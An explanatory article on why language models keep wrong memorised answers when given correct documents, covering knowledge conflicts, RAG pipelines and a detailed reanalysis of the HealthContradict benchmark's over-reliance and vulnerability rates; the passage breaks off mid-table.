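# Over-reliance on parametric knowledge: why language models keep wrong answers when given correct evidence

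## Two sources for an answer: memory and the supplied text

Over-reliance on parametric knowledge is a failure of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It occurs when a model has learned something false in training and still answers wrongly after a person or a search system gives it a text with the correct answer. Supplying text is the usual way to correct or update a model without retraining it, so this failure weakens the main fix available to people who use models that others built.

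A language model was asked, with no supplied text, which disease Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873, and it answered "malaria". According to a biographical passage, Tesla returned to Smiljan that year, caught cholera shortly after he arrived and spent nine months in bed. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) print the answer and the passage side by side in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. The example does not show whether the model switched to cholera once it had the passage.

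### What a model holds in its weights

A language model computes how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a text. It writes an answer by choosing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. These likelihoods depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of text. Predicting the word after "Tesla was born in" requires something equivalent to the fact, so training stores facts in the weights as a by-product. The weights stop changing when training ends.

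Nearly all current models are transformers, which stack two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward layers work on each position separately. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises research that treats the feed-forward layers as key-value memories. In simplified form, such a layer computes

FF(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₙ) vₙ

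Here x is the list of numbers that represents the text so far, and each key k is a pattern fixed in training. Each value v is what the layer adds when that pattern appears, and f lets strong matches through and reduces weak ones. If x resembles a key that responds to Tesla and illness, the layer adds the matching value, which makes certain next words more likely. A fact usually involves many keys across several layers, though researchers have traced some facts to specific parts of the network and edited them there.

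This memory has a limited size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, while *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) puts the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At those rates, a model with seven billion parameters could store between 1.75 and 3.15 gigabytes, far less than the text it trained on. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and a hundred passes over the data.

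Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights, without any supplied text. The term also covers false statements, which the model produces in the same way as true ones and just as fluently. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, note that this knowledge can be incomplete, incorrect or out of date, and that a model cannot point to the passage behind an answer even when the answer is right.

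The malaria answer is wrong but close. In *My Inventions III*, Tesla (1919) wrote of his school years in Carlstadt that "malaria fever never left me while there". He then went home and caught cholera on the day he arrived. A model that had learned a link between the young Tesla and malaria, but not the order of events, would make this error. This explanation is plausible, but the answer alone doesn't show where it came from.

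Researchers usually test what a model knows by asking it the question without a document, which gives its closed-book answer. This answer is only a sign of parametric knowledge, because rewording the question or random token sampling can change it. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) concludes that there is no single correct way to test a model's knowledge. In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) ask each question several times and count it as known only if the share of correct answers passes a threshold. By the same logic, a model that answers "malaria" once might have done so by chance, but answering it nine times out of ten would suggest that the answer is stored in its weights.

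### What the prompt adds

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, including the instructions, the question and anything else the user or software adds. Context here means text placed in the prompt for the model to use. Adding the Tesla passage to the prompt changes the input but not the weights. Attention layers can then carry the word "cholera" from the passage to the point where the model forms its answer. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) makes the same distinction between memories stored in the weights and recall from within the prompt.

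Memory and the supplied text both affect the same next-word probabilities, through the same computation. An ordinary model has no way to turn off the knowledge stored in its weights when it is given a document, and an instruction to use only the passage is just more text in the prompt.

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system automatically fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Patrick Lewis, Ethan Perez and colleagues introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They write that people can inspect and revise a collection of documents, or replace it as the world changes, which they cannot easily do with a model's weights.

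Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline similar to those used in industry in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. Before any question arrives, the software cuts the documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a list of numbers, an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. To answer the Tesla question, the retriever would embed it too and select the chunks with the closest embeddings. A second model, the reranker, would compare each of these chunks with the question more carefully and reorder them. The top few would go into the prompt of a language model, the generator, which could draw on both the passage about cholera and the weights that produced "malaria" to write its answer.

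In that design, the engineer fixes the order of steps in advance. Tang and colleagues contrast it with newer agentic systems, in which the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. In both designs, the generator has to combine the retrieved text with what it learned in training.

### When memory and document disagree

A knowledge conflict occurs when the model's closed-book answer disagrees with the supplied document. A closed-book answer can be wrong without creating a conflict. Had the model answered "an infectious disease", a grader would probably mark it wrong as too vague, but nothing in the passage contradicts it, so Kortukov and colleagues filter out such cases. They write that conflicts ordinarily arise because facts go out of date after training, users apply a general model to a specialised field, or training text contains falsehoods. *Desiderata for the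 Context Use of Question Answering Systems* gives medicine, where new treatments keep arriving, as an example of a field in which responding flexibly to new text may matter more than storing more facts.

The model's memory and the supplied document can each be right or wrong, which makes four combinations. For the right-hand column below, suppose someone changed the Tesla passage to read "typhus".

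| | Document right (cholera) | Document wrong (typhus) |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory right (cholera)** | Answer cholera; the two sources agree. | Keep cholera and set the document aside. |
| **Memory wrong (malaria)** | Drop malaria and answer cholera. **Over-reliance on parametric knowledge occurs in this cell.** | Neither source has the answer. Admit as much, or search further. |

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call the ideal behaviour situated faithfulness, meaning that the model gives the correct answer whenever either its memory or the document contains it. But the model isn't told whether its memory or the document is correct. It has only two candidate answers and whatever supports each of them. In the Tesla case, the passage gives a year, a place and the course of the illness, while "malaria" comes with no source, so a careful reader would go with the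 passage.

When memory is wrong and the document is right, a model can fail by repeating "malaria", naming some third disease, or declining to answer. The first is a retained answer, a wrong closed-book answer that the model repeats unchanged after it is given a correct document. Sun and colleagues count declining as a failure too, because the passage was sufficient. When neither memory nor the passages hold the answer, they want the model to say "I don't know", and they train against even a correct answer, arguing that lucky guesses encourage speculation. Unlike the grid above, theirs sorts passages by whether they contain the answer, so passages that omit the answer and passages that give a false one fall in the same column.

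### Three failures that look the same from outside

A user who gets the wrong answer "malaria" from a RAG system cannot tell from the answer whether the system retrieved the evidence and ignored it or never retrieved it. Tang and colleagues point out that evaluations based only on the final answer also fail to distinguish these two failures, which need quite different fixes.

The passage may never have reached the model. If the software cuts the Tesla passage just after the word "cholera", a chunk that begins with nine months in bed could rank highly for a question about illness and still not name the disease. Leung and colleagues describe a real case involving a travel company. The sentence naming its new online booking platform fell outside the retrieved chunk, and the system replied that the documents did not specify the platform. The system can also find a document but not pass it to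 the generator, which *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024) treats as a separate category. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) distinguishes badly aimed searches from sound searches that failed to retrieve the evidence. In each of these cases, "malaria" is a closed-book answer, and better retrieval might fix it.

The supplied passage may also fail to contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille does. A passage stating only that Tesla nearly died in 1873 would be insufficient. A model that answers "malaria" after reading it should have abstained, but it has not overridden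 any evidence. A context can be sufficient without being correct, so the altered passage with "typhus" in it also meets the definition.

Published labels do not always match this distinction. Leung and colleagues illustrate their category "parametric overreliance" with a question about a company's liabilities that the documents could not answer. The model worked out a figure using general financial knowledge when it should have declined. This use of the term is reasonable, but it is broader than the failure in the lower-left cell, where the supplied text contained the correct answer.

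The last possibility is that the model used the document but misread it. Leung and colleagues tested a system with a question about the sentences two defendants had received. It gave one correctly but, for the other, reported a right of appeal within 30 days. It had mixed up facts about two people, and nothing suggests that a remembered answer interfered. *UniKnow* (2025) counts contextual errors, which are wrong answers taken from the document, separately from parametric errors, which are wrong answers that come from the model's own false knowledge.

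Comparing the model's answers with and without the passage separates many of these cases. If the model says "malaria" both times and the passage doesn't mention malaria, the answer probably came from memory. If it says "typhus" and a neighbour in the passage had typhus, misreading is more likely. Tang and colleagues recommend comparing the closed-book answer, the answer with whatever the system retrieved, and the answer with evidence known to be correct. A system that succeeds only with the last probably has a retrieval problem. Some cases remain ambiguous. Tesla's memoir mentions malaria shortly before the cholera, so if the retriever had returned the memoir instead of the biographical passage, "malaria" could have come from memory, the text, or both. The over-reliance rate, the share of wrong closed-book answers that stay wrong with a correct document, does not distinguish retained answers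 from misreadings.

### Documents can be wrong too

Making the model follow the document every time would fix the Tesla case and the others in the lower-left cell, where the model keeps a wrong answer despite a correct document. It would also guarantee an error in the upper-right cell, where the model had the correct answer and the document did not. Huang and colleagues list the usual causes of bad documents: unintentional misinformation online, deliberate deception, careless human input and outdated data.

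The Tesla passage may itself contain an error. It places his illness in Smiljan, his birthplace, but Tesla wrote that he had returned to Gospić, a nearby town. The passage is reliable on which disease he caught, but a model that follows it may well be wrong about where he caught it. Trust in a document therefore has to depend on the particular claim rather than on a blanket rule.

Documents also contradict one another. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) pairs health questions with documents that take opposite sides. For the question of whether coffee can help people lose weight, one document recommends green coffee and the other dismisses the idea. The dataset gives "yes" as the factual answer, citing a meta-analysis of caffeine intake. Tone would be a poor guide here, since the document that supports the correct answer reads like an advertisement. A model instructed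 to follow its document would answer yes or no depending on which one the retriever returned.

How much the rule costs depends on the documents. Let p be the share of questions for which the document is right, and m the share of the remaining questions that the model can answer correctly from memory. Always following the document gives an accuracy of p at best. A perfect judge of when to follow it would reach

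p + (1 − p) m

If the supplied text is right 90% of the time and the model's memory 60% of the time, always following the text gets 90% of answers right, while a perfect judge of which source to trust gets 96%. Huang and colleagues pair every question once with a correct document and once with an incorrect one, so the text is right only half the time. With the same memory accuracy, always following the text then gets 50%, and a perfect judge gets 80%. A company that answers questions from its own well-kept manuals therefore loses little accuracy by telling the model to always follow them, but a system that searches the open web loses a good deal more.

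## Conditional failure rates and the HealthContradict test

The over-reliance rate (OR) measures how often a model repeats a wrong answer despite a correct document, leaving out questions it could answer without the document. Accuracy alone cannot show this because it includes those questions. Zhang and colleagues defined OR in December 2025 for HealthContradict, the dataset that contains the coffee example, together with a counterpart for misleading documents, the vulnerability rate (VM).

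### Questions, documents and prompts

The questions come from the Health Misinformation Track of TREC, a series of shared tests for search researchers run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Experts gave each question an answer backed by scientific evidence, and the institute's assessors labelled web pages by the answer each page supported. Of 130 questions from three years of the track, 81 had suitable labels and enough pages on both sides. Examples include whether copper bracelets reduce arthritis pain, whether antibiotics can treat whooping cough and whether vaccines are linked to autism. At least one item is an instruction to find documents about antidepressants for back pain, which has no yes-or-no answer.

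Zhang and colleagues paired each page supporting "yes" with a page supporting "no" and never used a page twice. This gave 920 instances, an average of 11 per question. The pages are ordinary websites rather than journal articles, and they range from 23 to 30,444 words, with an average of 2,347. A page counts as correct if it takes the same side as the scientific evidence. The right answer is "no" for 73.5% of the instances, so a program that always answered "no" would get that score.

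Each instance appears under five conditions: no document, the correct document alone, the incorrect document alone, and both documents in either order. The first prompt tells the model to answer from its parametric knowledge, and the other four tell it to answer from the given context. The test takes whichever of YES and NO has the higher logit as the model's answer, so the model cannot decline to answer.

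The six open models have one to eight billion parameters and form three pairs, each with a general model and a biomedical version made by training it further. Meditron3-8B, for example, is a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues also tested two commercial OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No document | Correct only | Incorrect only | Correct first, then incorrect | Incorrect first, then correct |
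|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.3 | 28.6 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 27.6 |
| BioMed-Llama-3.2-1B | 33.8 | 48.3 | 35.2 | 51.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 76.7 | 54.7 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8 | 87.6 | 41.5 | 70.2 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
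| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |

Without documents, the models with at least 7B parameters all score between 77% and 84%, not far above the 73.5% they would get by always answering "no". Their scores differ much more when they are given documents. Llama-3.1-8B and Meditron3-8B are less than three points apart on each of three standard medical question sets, but 21 points apart on HealthContradict when both are given the correct document.

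Three of the general models did worse with a correct document than with none. The smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, answered "yes" to almost everything when given a document, correct or not, so its score was close to 26.5%, the share of instances whose answer is "yes". Llama-3.1-8B's drop from 77.9% to 70.0% matters more because the paper's headline rate of over-reliance comes from this model.

### The two rates

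Both rates are conditional, which means that each covers only the instances that meet a starting condition.

OR = (wrong without a document and still wrong with the correct one) ÷ (wrong without a document)

VM = (right without a document but wrong with the incorrect one) ÷ (right without a document)

Two of the paper's worked cases show how instances count toward these fractions. Without a document, Meditron3-8B answered "no" when asked whether coffee can help people lose weight. The dataset counts that answer as wrong, and the model changed it to "yes" when given the correct document. This instance adds one to the denominator of the OR fraction but not to the numerator. When asked whether mobile phones can cause cancer, both models correctly answered "no" from memory. With the incorrect document, Llama-3.1-8B switched to "yes" at a probability of 0.87, which adds one to both the numerator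 and denominator of its VM fraction. Meditron3-8B still answered "no", though the probability of that answer dropped from 0.74 to 0.59.

Across all instances, Zhang and colleagues report an OR of 66.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 38.3% for Meditron3-8B. So when Llama began with a wrong answer, a correct web page failed to correct it about two times in three. They report a VM of 58.7% for Llama and 31.9% for Meditron.

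### Rebuilding the counts

The paper doesn't report the number of instances behind these rates, but they can be calculated from its accuracy table. Without a document, Llama was wrong on 22.1% of 920 instances, or about 203. An OR of 66.5% means that about 135 of those stayed wrong with the correct document. Llama's accuracy in that condition was 70.0%, which leaves 276 wrong answers. The other 141 must be cases that Llama had right from memory and got wrong after reading a page that supported the right answer. The same steps for Meditron give the second column below. These counts are calculated from published figures, so each could be off by one or so.

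| Instances out of 920 | Llama-3.1-8B | Meditron3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without a document | 203 | 162 |
| … still wrong with the correct document | 135 | 62 |
| … corrected by it | 68 | 100 |
| Right without a document | 717 | 758 |
| … newly wrong with the correct document | 141 | 20 |
| … newly wrong with the incorrect document | 371 | 216 |

Zhang and colleagues separately report that, when given the correct document, Llama switched to a wrong answer on 15.3% of instances and Meditron switched to a right one on 10.9%. Those shares come to 141 and 100 instances, which match the table and support the reconstruction.

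For Llama, the correct documents turned about twice as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Slightly more than half of its errors in that condition were on questions it had answered correctly from memory. OR excludes these cases by design, because it covers only questions the model got wrong closed-book. The 141 new errors suggest that Llama handled these long pages badly in general, whereas the 66.5% alone would suggest that it ignored documents in favour of memory. Meditron had only 20 new errors, so over-reliance accounts for about three quarters of its errors with the correct document.

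The last row of the table comes from the paper's switching shares, but the published figures are inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues report that the incorrect document switched Llama from right to wrong on 40.3% of all instances, or about 371. That is 51.7% of the 717 instances Llama had right, but the reported VM is 58.7%. For Meditron, 23.5% of all instances is about 216, or 28.5% of the 758 it had right, but the reported VM is 31.9%. Rounding cannot explain Llama's seven-point gap, which amounts to about 50 instances. The journal version, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in January 2026, repeats both sets of numbers.

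The switching shares are more believable than the reported VM. Llama gave 572 wrong answers with the incorrect document. If 371 of them were new, as the switching shares imply, then 201 of its 203 original errors stayed wrong and two became right. If the reported VM were correct, about 421 would be new, and about 52 of the original errors would have become right after the model read a page arguing for the same error. The calculations below therefore use the switching shares, 51.7% and 28.5%.

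### Whether over-reliance is the likelier failure

Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models are more likely to fail through over-reliance than through misleading documents. The conditional rates for the two models they analysed this way point in that direction, and the recomputed VM widens the gap. Llama failed in 66.5% of cases where a document could have corrected it and 51.7% of cases where one could have misled it. Meditron's rates were 38.3% and 28.5%.

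But the two percentages have different denominators. Llama started with 717 right answers and only 203 wrong ones. Incorrect documents caused 371 new errors, while 135 of the original errors remained when it was given correct documents. For Meditron the numbers are 216 and 62. Misleading documents therefore accounted for roughly three times as many errors as over-reliance in this test, where every question comes with one correct and one incorrect page. Over-reliance would account for a larger share in a system whose retriever mostly finds correct pages, and would become the larger source of errors if the retriever found them often enough.

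The claim also fails for the commercial models, even as a comparison of rates. Zhang and colleagues give no OR or VM for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, but the accuracy table sets limits on both. The answers that are wrong in both runs cannot outnumber all the wrong answers given with the correct document, so

OR ≤ (share wrong with the correct document) ÷ (share wrong without a document)

For GPT-4o this is 2.5 ÷ 22.5, or about 11%, and for GPT-4.1-mini it is 4.5 ÷ 19.8, or about 23%. A similar argument gives a lower limit for VM. When accuracy falls from one condition to another, at least that many right answers must have turned wrong:

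VM ≥ (accuracy without a document − accuracy with the incorrect one) ÷ (accuracy without a document)

This is at least 17% for GPT-4o and at least 47% for GPT-4.1-mini. For both models, the lowest possible VM is above the highest possible OR. GPT-4o gave about 207 wrong closed-book answers and corrected at least 184 of them when given the correct documents.

Newer open models behave more like the commercial pair. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, ran all 920 instances on six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They kept the original prompt wording and YES/NO scoring but put each prompt into the model's chat format where one existed. Every entry in the next table is calculated by applying the two limits to the published accuracies of these models and the commercial ones.

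| Model | Test | OR at most | VM at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Zhang and colleagues | 11% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Zhang and colleagues | 23% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B | Han and colleagues | 26% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | Han and colleagues | 33% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Han and colleagues | 43% | 58% |
| Phi-4 | Han and colleagues | 44% | 46% |
| Meditron3-8B | Han and colleagues | 58% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Han and colleagues | 73% | 55% |

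Being misled is the more likely failure for the first six models in the table, whatever the exact rates. For Meditron and Llama, the only two models Zhang and colleagues used to support their claim, the limits don't settle which failure is more likely.

The re-run also shows that the original figures depend heavily on the set-up. With the chat format, the correct document raised Llama's accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8%, whereas in the first study it lowered accuracy by almost eight points. Llama gave about 158 wrong answers with the correct document, down from 276 in the first study. Meditron's accuracy with the incorrect document, however, fell from 60.8% in the first study to 42.8% in the re-run, so its VM was at least 49%, compared with the 31.9% that Zhang and colleagues reported. They had described Meditron's resistance to incorrect documents as a strength of biomedical training, but most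 of that resistance disappeared in the re-run. The chat format is the most likely cause, since Zhang and colleagues don't describe using one, though other details of the software may have differed too.

Results from a different kind of test agree with those of the newer models. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions about common sense and arithmetic, along with a short claim, attributed to a user or a document, that one of the options was right. When a model had been wrong on its own, it accepted a correct claim 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and the source. When it had been right, it kept its answer against a false claim only 31% to 41% of the time. These rates correspond to an OR of 10% to 22% and a VM of 59% to 69%. A short claim is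 much easier to take in than a 2,000-word web page, so these figures probably understate how often models resist real documents.

### When an error repeats by chance

A model that tossed a coin for every answer would have an OR of 50%, because half of its wrong answers would be wrong again by chance. It would have no stored belief to over-rely on. A high OR therefore needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance, which is 50% only for a model that guesses throughout. If a model's answers with the document were independent of its closed-book answers, its OR would equal its overall error rate with correct documents. That would be 30% for Llama and 9% for Meditron, well below the 66.5% and 38.3% that Zhang and colleagues found.

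*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, makes this comparison directly with a ratio. It presents each question with two different sets of documents, then divides the chance of an error on the second set after an error on the first by the chance of an error on the second set after a correct answer on the first. A ratio of 1 would mean that the errors are random. The Gemini model tested had a ratio of 10.7, which *MortarBench* takes as evidence of consistent false beliefs.

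The counts above allow the same calculation for HealthContradict, with the closed-book run as the first version. Given the correct document, Llama was wrong on 66.5% of the instances it had first got wrong and 19.7% of those it had first got right, a ratio of 3.4. For Meditron, the figures are 38.3% and 2.6%, a ratio of about 14.5. Meditron repeated a smaller share of its errors than Llama, but its errors with the correct document fell much more heavily on questions it had first got wrong, while more of Llama's look like noise.

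Some of Llama's persistence comes from a general tendency to answer "yes". Besides accuracy, Zhang and colleagues report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on "yes" and "no" questions. Llama's two scores, both without a document and with the correct one, are consistent only if nearly every error is a "yes" where the correct answer is "no". Meditron's closed-book errors are split about evenly between wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers. A model with Llama's tendency to answer "yes" but no memory of particular questions would answer "yes" on the same share of "no" instances regardless of its earlier answers. With Llama's error count, this would give an OR of about 41%. The observed 66.5% is well above that, so something about particular questions does persist, but the effect is smaller than the raw rate suggests.

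Asking each question in both directions would distinguish a learned claim from a bias toward one answer. A model that has learned the claim that copper bracelets relieve arthritis should answer "yes" when asked whether they help and "no" when asked whether they are useless. A model biased toward "yes" would answer "yes" to both.

A related problem is that the test takes whichever logit is higher, so a closed-book answer with a probability of 0.51 counts the same as one with a probability of 0.99. Meditron's wrong "no" on coffee had a probability of only 0.59, and a small change of wording might have reversed it. For correct answers, Sun and colleagues ask repeatedly and apply a threshold, which would work for wrong answers too. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) varies the threshold from one correct answer in eight to seven in eight. The YES/NO scoring gives the same result each time for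 the same prompt, so the repetitions would have to vary the wording. Only questions that the model got wrong under most wordings would then enter the denominator of OR.

### Why 920 instances are fewer than they seem

The 920 closed-book answers come from only 81 different prompts. A model answers the coffee question once without a document, and that answer counts for every pair of pages about coffee. If the answer is wrong, all of those instances enter the OR calculation together.

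Some topics also have many more pages than others. Three websites whose names refer to electromagnetic fields, mobile-phone radiation and phantom phone vibrations supply 40 of the 1,840 documents, presumably for the questions on mobile phones and wifi. A model that is wrong about phones and cancer could therefore have a noticeably different OR from one that is wrong about a topic with a single pair of pages.

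If instances were spread evenly across questions, Llama's 203 wrong closed-book answers would represent about 18 questions, and Meditron's 162 about 14. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error treats all 203 as separate observations and gives Llama an OR between 60% and 73%. If all the instances of a question succeeded or failed together, there would be only 18 observations, and the interval would run from about 45% to 88%. The correct width is somewhere between these two, because different pages about one topic can produce different answers. The wider interval includes 50%, the rate expected from coin-tossing, and overlaps with Meditron's.

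Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard correction. It starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a term for questions that belong together:

SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all pairs i ≠ j in the same cluster

Here n is the number of instances, sᵢ is the score on one instance (1 or 0), and s̄ is the average score. If two instances of the same question tend to be wrong together, the product of their deviations from s̄ is positive and the margin grows. If they vary independently, the products cancel out and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times the ordinary one. On another reading test it was only 10% larger, so the correction has to be estimated from the data.

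Even this correction is doubtful, because it relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of many independent observations, and there are only 18 questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compares several ways of calculating intervals for small sets of grouped questions and recommends a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate around a common average. Applying it to HealthContradict would require the results for each question. For a new dataset, it would be better to have more questions with fewer pages each.

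The significance tests in the original paper have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.006 for Meditron's 4.5-point lead over Llama when neither model was given documents. They ran the test on all 920 instances, but each model had given only 81 closed-book answers, and the lead amounts to a net difference of about four questions with an average number of instances each.

### Instructions and length

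The OR calculation compares a closed-book prompt with one that includes a document, but the two prompts also have different instructions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this could influence the results.

The prompt tells the model to answer from the given context. For VM that context is wrong, so a model that follows the instruction counts as having failed. A high VM could therefore mean that a model is easily misled or that it follows instructions well. OR uses a correct document, so a model that still gives its old answer has failed to follow the instruction.

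In tests by Li and colleagues, the Qwen3-8B model in its reasoning mode kept 45% of its right answers against false claims under a neutral instruction. This rose to 57% when they told it to rely only on its own knowledge and fell to 33% when they told it to rely only on the user. To remove the problem, HealthContradict would need one neutral instruction for all five conditions. Running each condition again with an explicit instruction to follow the document would then show the effect of that instruction separately.

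The prompts also differ greatly in length. A closed-book prompt is a couple of sentences, whereas an average page adds more than 2,000 words. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that length can lower accuracy even when the extra text contains nothing distracting. In their strictest test, they put filler between the evidence and the question and blocked the model from attending to it, so that only the distance between the two changed. With 3,750 tokens of filler, somewhat more than an average HealthContradict page, Llama's accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell by 11 points.

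Zhang and colleagues found that Llama and Meditron both did best with the shortest documents, which fits this explanation. Length might account for many of the 141 right answers that Llama lost after reading a correct page, and for some of the 135 old errors that it kept. It cannot be the whole cause, because the same pages improved Llama's accuracy in the re-run. A fair baseline would add blank space or unrelated text to the closed-book prompt until it was as long as the prompt with the document. Du and colleagues have already used both blank space and masked filler. Cutting each page down to the passage that answers the question would also test the effect of length.

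### Two possible answers

The YES/NO format makes it especially hard to tell whether a model kept its earlier answer or misread the evidence. If the correct answer is "no", a model that is wrong both without the evidence and with it must have answered "yes" both times, because there is only one wrong answer.

Models could plausibly misread these pages. Han and colleagues quote from both documents for the question of whether exercise can lower cholesterol, which the dataset answers "yes". The quoted passage from the correct document recommends workouts because they can raise protective HDL cholesterol and reduce triglycerides, another kind of blood fat. It doesn't state that cholesterol goes down. Even a careful reading could lead a model to answer "no", because one form of cholesterol goes up. The incorrect document addresses the question more directly, stating that exercise "doesn't directly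 lower cholesterol". GPT-4o's results suggest that most of the correct pages are clear enough for a strong model, but a smaller model may still misread pages that GPT-4o understands.

Within the current format, it would help to ask a second question after recording the model's answer: which side does the document take, regardless of the model's own answer about the health claim? If the model names the correct side but has kept its old answer, it identified the document's position without using the evidence. If it names the wrong side, the error is at least partly in the reading, though a strong prior belief could distort this second answer too.

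When a question has more than two possible answers, a model that is still wrong after reading a correct document may have repeated its closed-book error or made a new one. Li and colleagues divide a model's probabilities among the correct option, one selected wrong option and all the rest. If the selected wrong option were the model's closed-book error, this division would distinguish the two cases. With open questions, the model answers in its own words and can likewise give the correct answer, repeat its closed-book error or make a new one.

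## How often real documents fail to correct a wrong answer

Published rates for this failure range from below 1% to about two thirds. Much of the spread comes from whether researchers count only cases where the model keeps its original wrong answer or count every answer that is still wrong, as the over-reliance rate (OR) does. Tests with open-ended questions can measure both rates on the same data.

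### Early tests with altered documents

The best-known early figures come from documents that researchers deliberately made false. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions paired with passages that answer them and replaced the answer throughout each passage with a different entity of the same type, a method they call entity substitution. One altered passage had the United States declaring war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

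Each reply was the original answer, the substitute or something else. The memorisation ratio compares the first two:

memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

If a model gives the original answer to 20% of the questions, the substitute to 48% and something else to 32%, its ratio is 20 ÷ (20 + 48), or 29%.

Longpre and colleagues mainly tested versions of T5, a Google language model, that they had trained further on one of two question sets. Models trained on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on NewsQA, a set about news stories, did so up to 75% of the time. The ratio also rose with model size. For questions that were in the training set, or whose answers were, it rose from below 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

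The altered document was false and a model that answered "Germany" was right, so these figures don't measure over-reliance in the sense of the Tesla case. Longpre and colleagues treated the document as the authority because they wanted to know whether such systems could keep up with changing facts. The high figures also depend on the extra training. For a model trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in the training set and 1.5% on those whose answers had not.

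A low ratio is also hard to interpret. Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, which a model can do by copying the answer from the passage. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that the lowest ratios may include questions whose original answer the model never knew. The ratio also ignores answers that match neither the original answer nor the substituted one, and these were common. One model had correctly translated "El Pollo Loco" as "The Crazy Chicken", but answered "the oiled bird" when the passage was altered to give the meaning as "Chile".

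Later studies using false text found lower rates in some settings and showed that results depended strongly on wording. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested a model that reads many passages at once and found that 2% to 15% memorisation remained after every passage had been altered. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Changing only the wording of the question changed reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points (the abstract gives 80). Replacing the bare statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to give the answer in the text.

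### Real passages and wrong memories

Kortukov and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which the model's answer was wrong and a real passage contained the right one. The figures for Llama2-7B on Natural Questions illustrate their three-stage procedure.

1. They asked all 12,836 questions closed-book. Llama got 5,617 right and 7,219 wrong.
2. They removed the right answers, along with 303 wrong ones that did not contradict the passage. This left 6,916 knowledge conflicts.
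3. They asked the remaining questions again with the passage in the prompt and sorted the replies into correct updates, retained answers and incorrect updates, which are new wrong answers.

A small model called BEM, trained to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, graded the answers. Kortukov and colleagues ran the procedure on six question sets. Natural Questions, SQuAD and HotpotQA use passages from Wikipedia, NewsQA uses news articles, and TriviaQA and SearchQA pair trivia questions with text from the web. The table gives the two kinds of failure as percentages of all conflicts.

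| Question set | Llama2-7B: retained | Llama2-7B: new error | Mixtral-8x7B: retained | Mixtral-8x7B: new error | GPT-3.5: retained | GPT-3.5: new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.4 | 19.0 | 1.7 | 21.4 | 1.7 | 14.3 |
| SQuAD | 0.4 | 9.3 | 0.1 | 10.9 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
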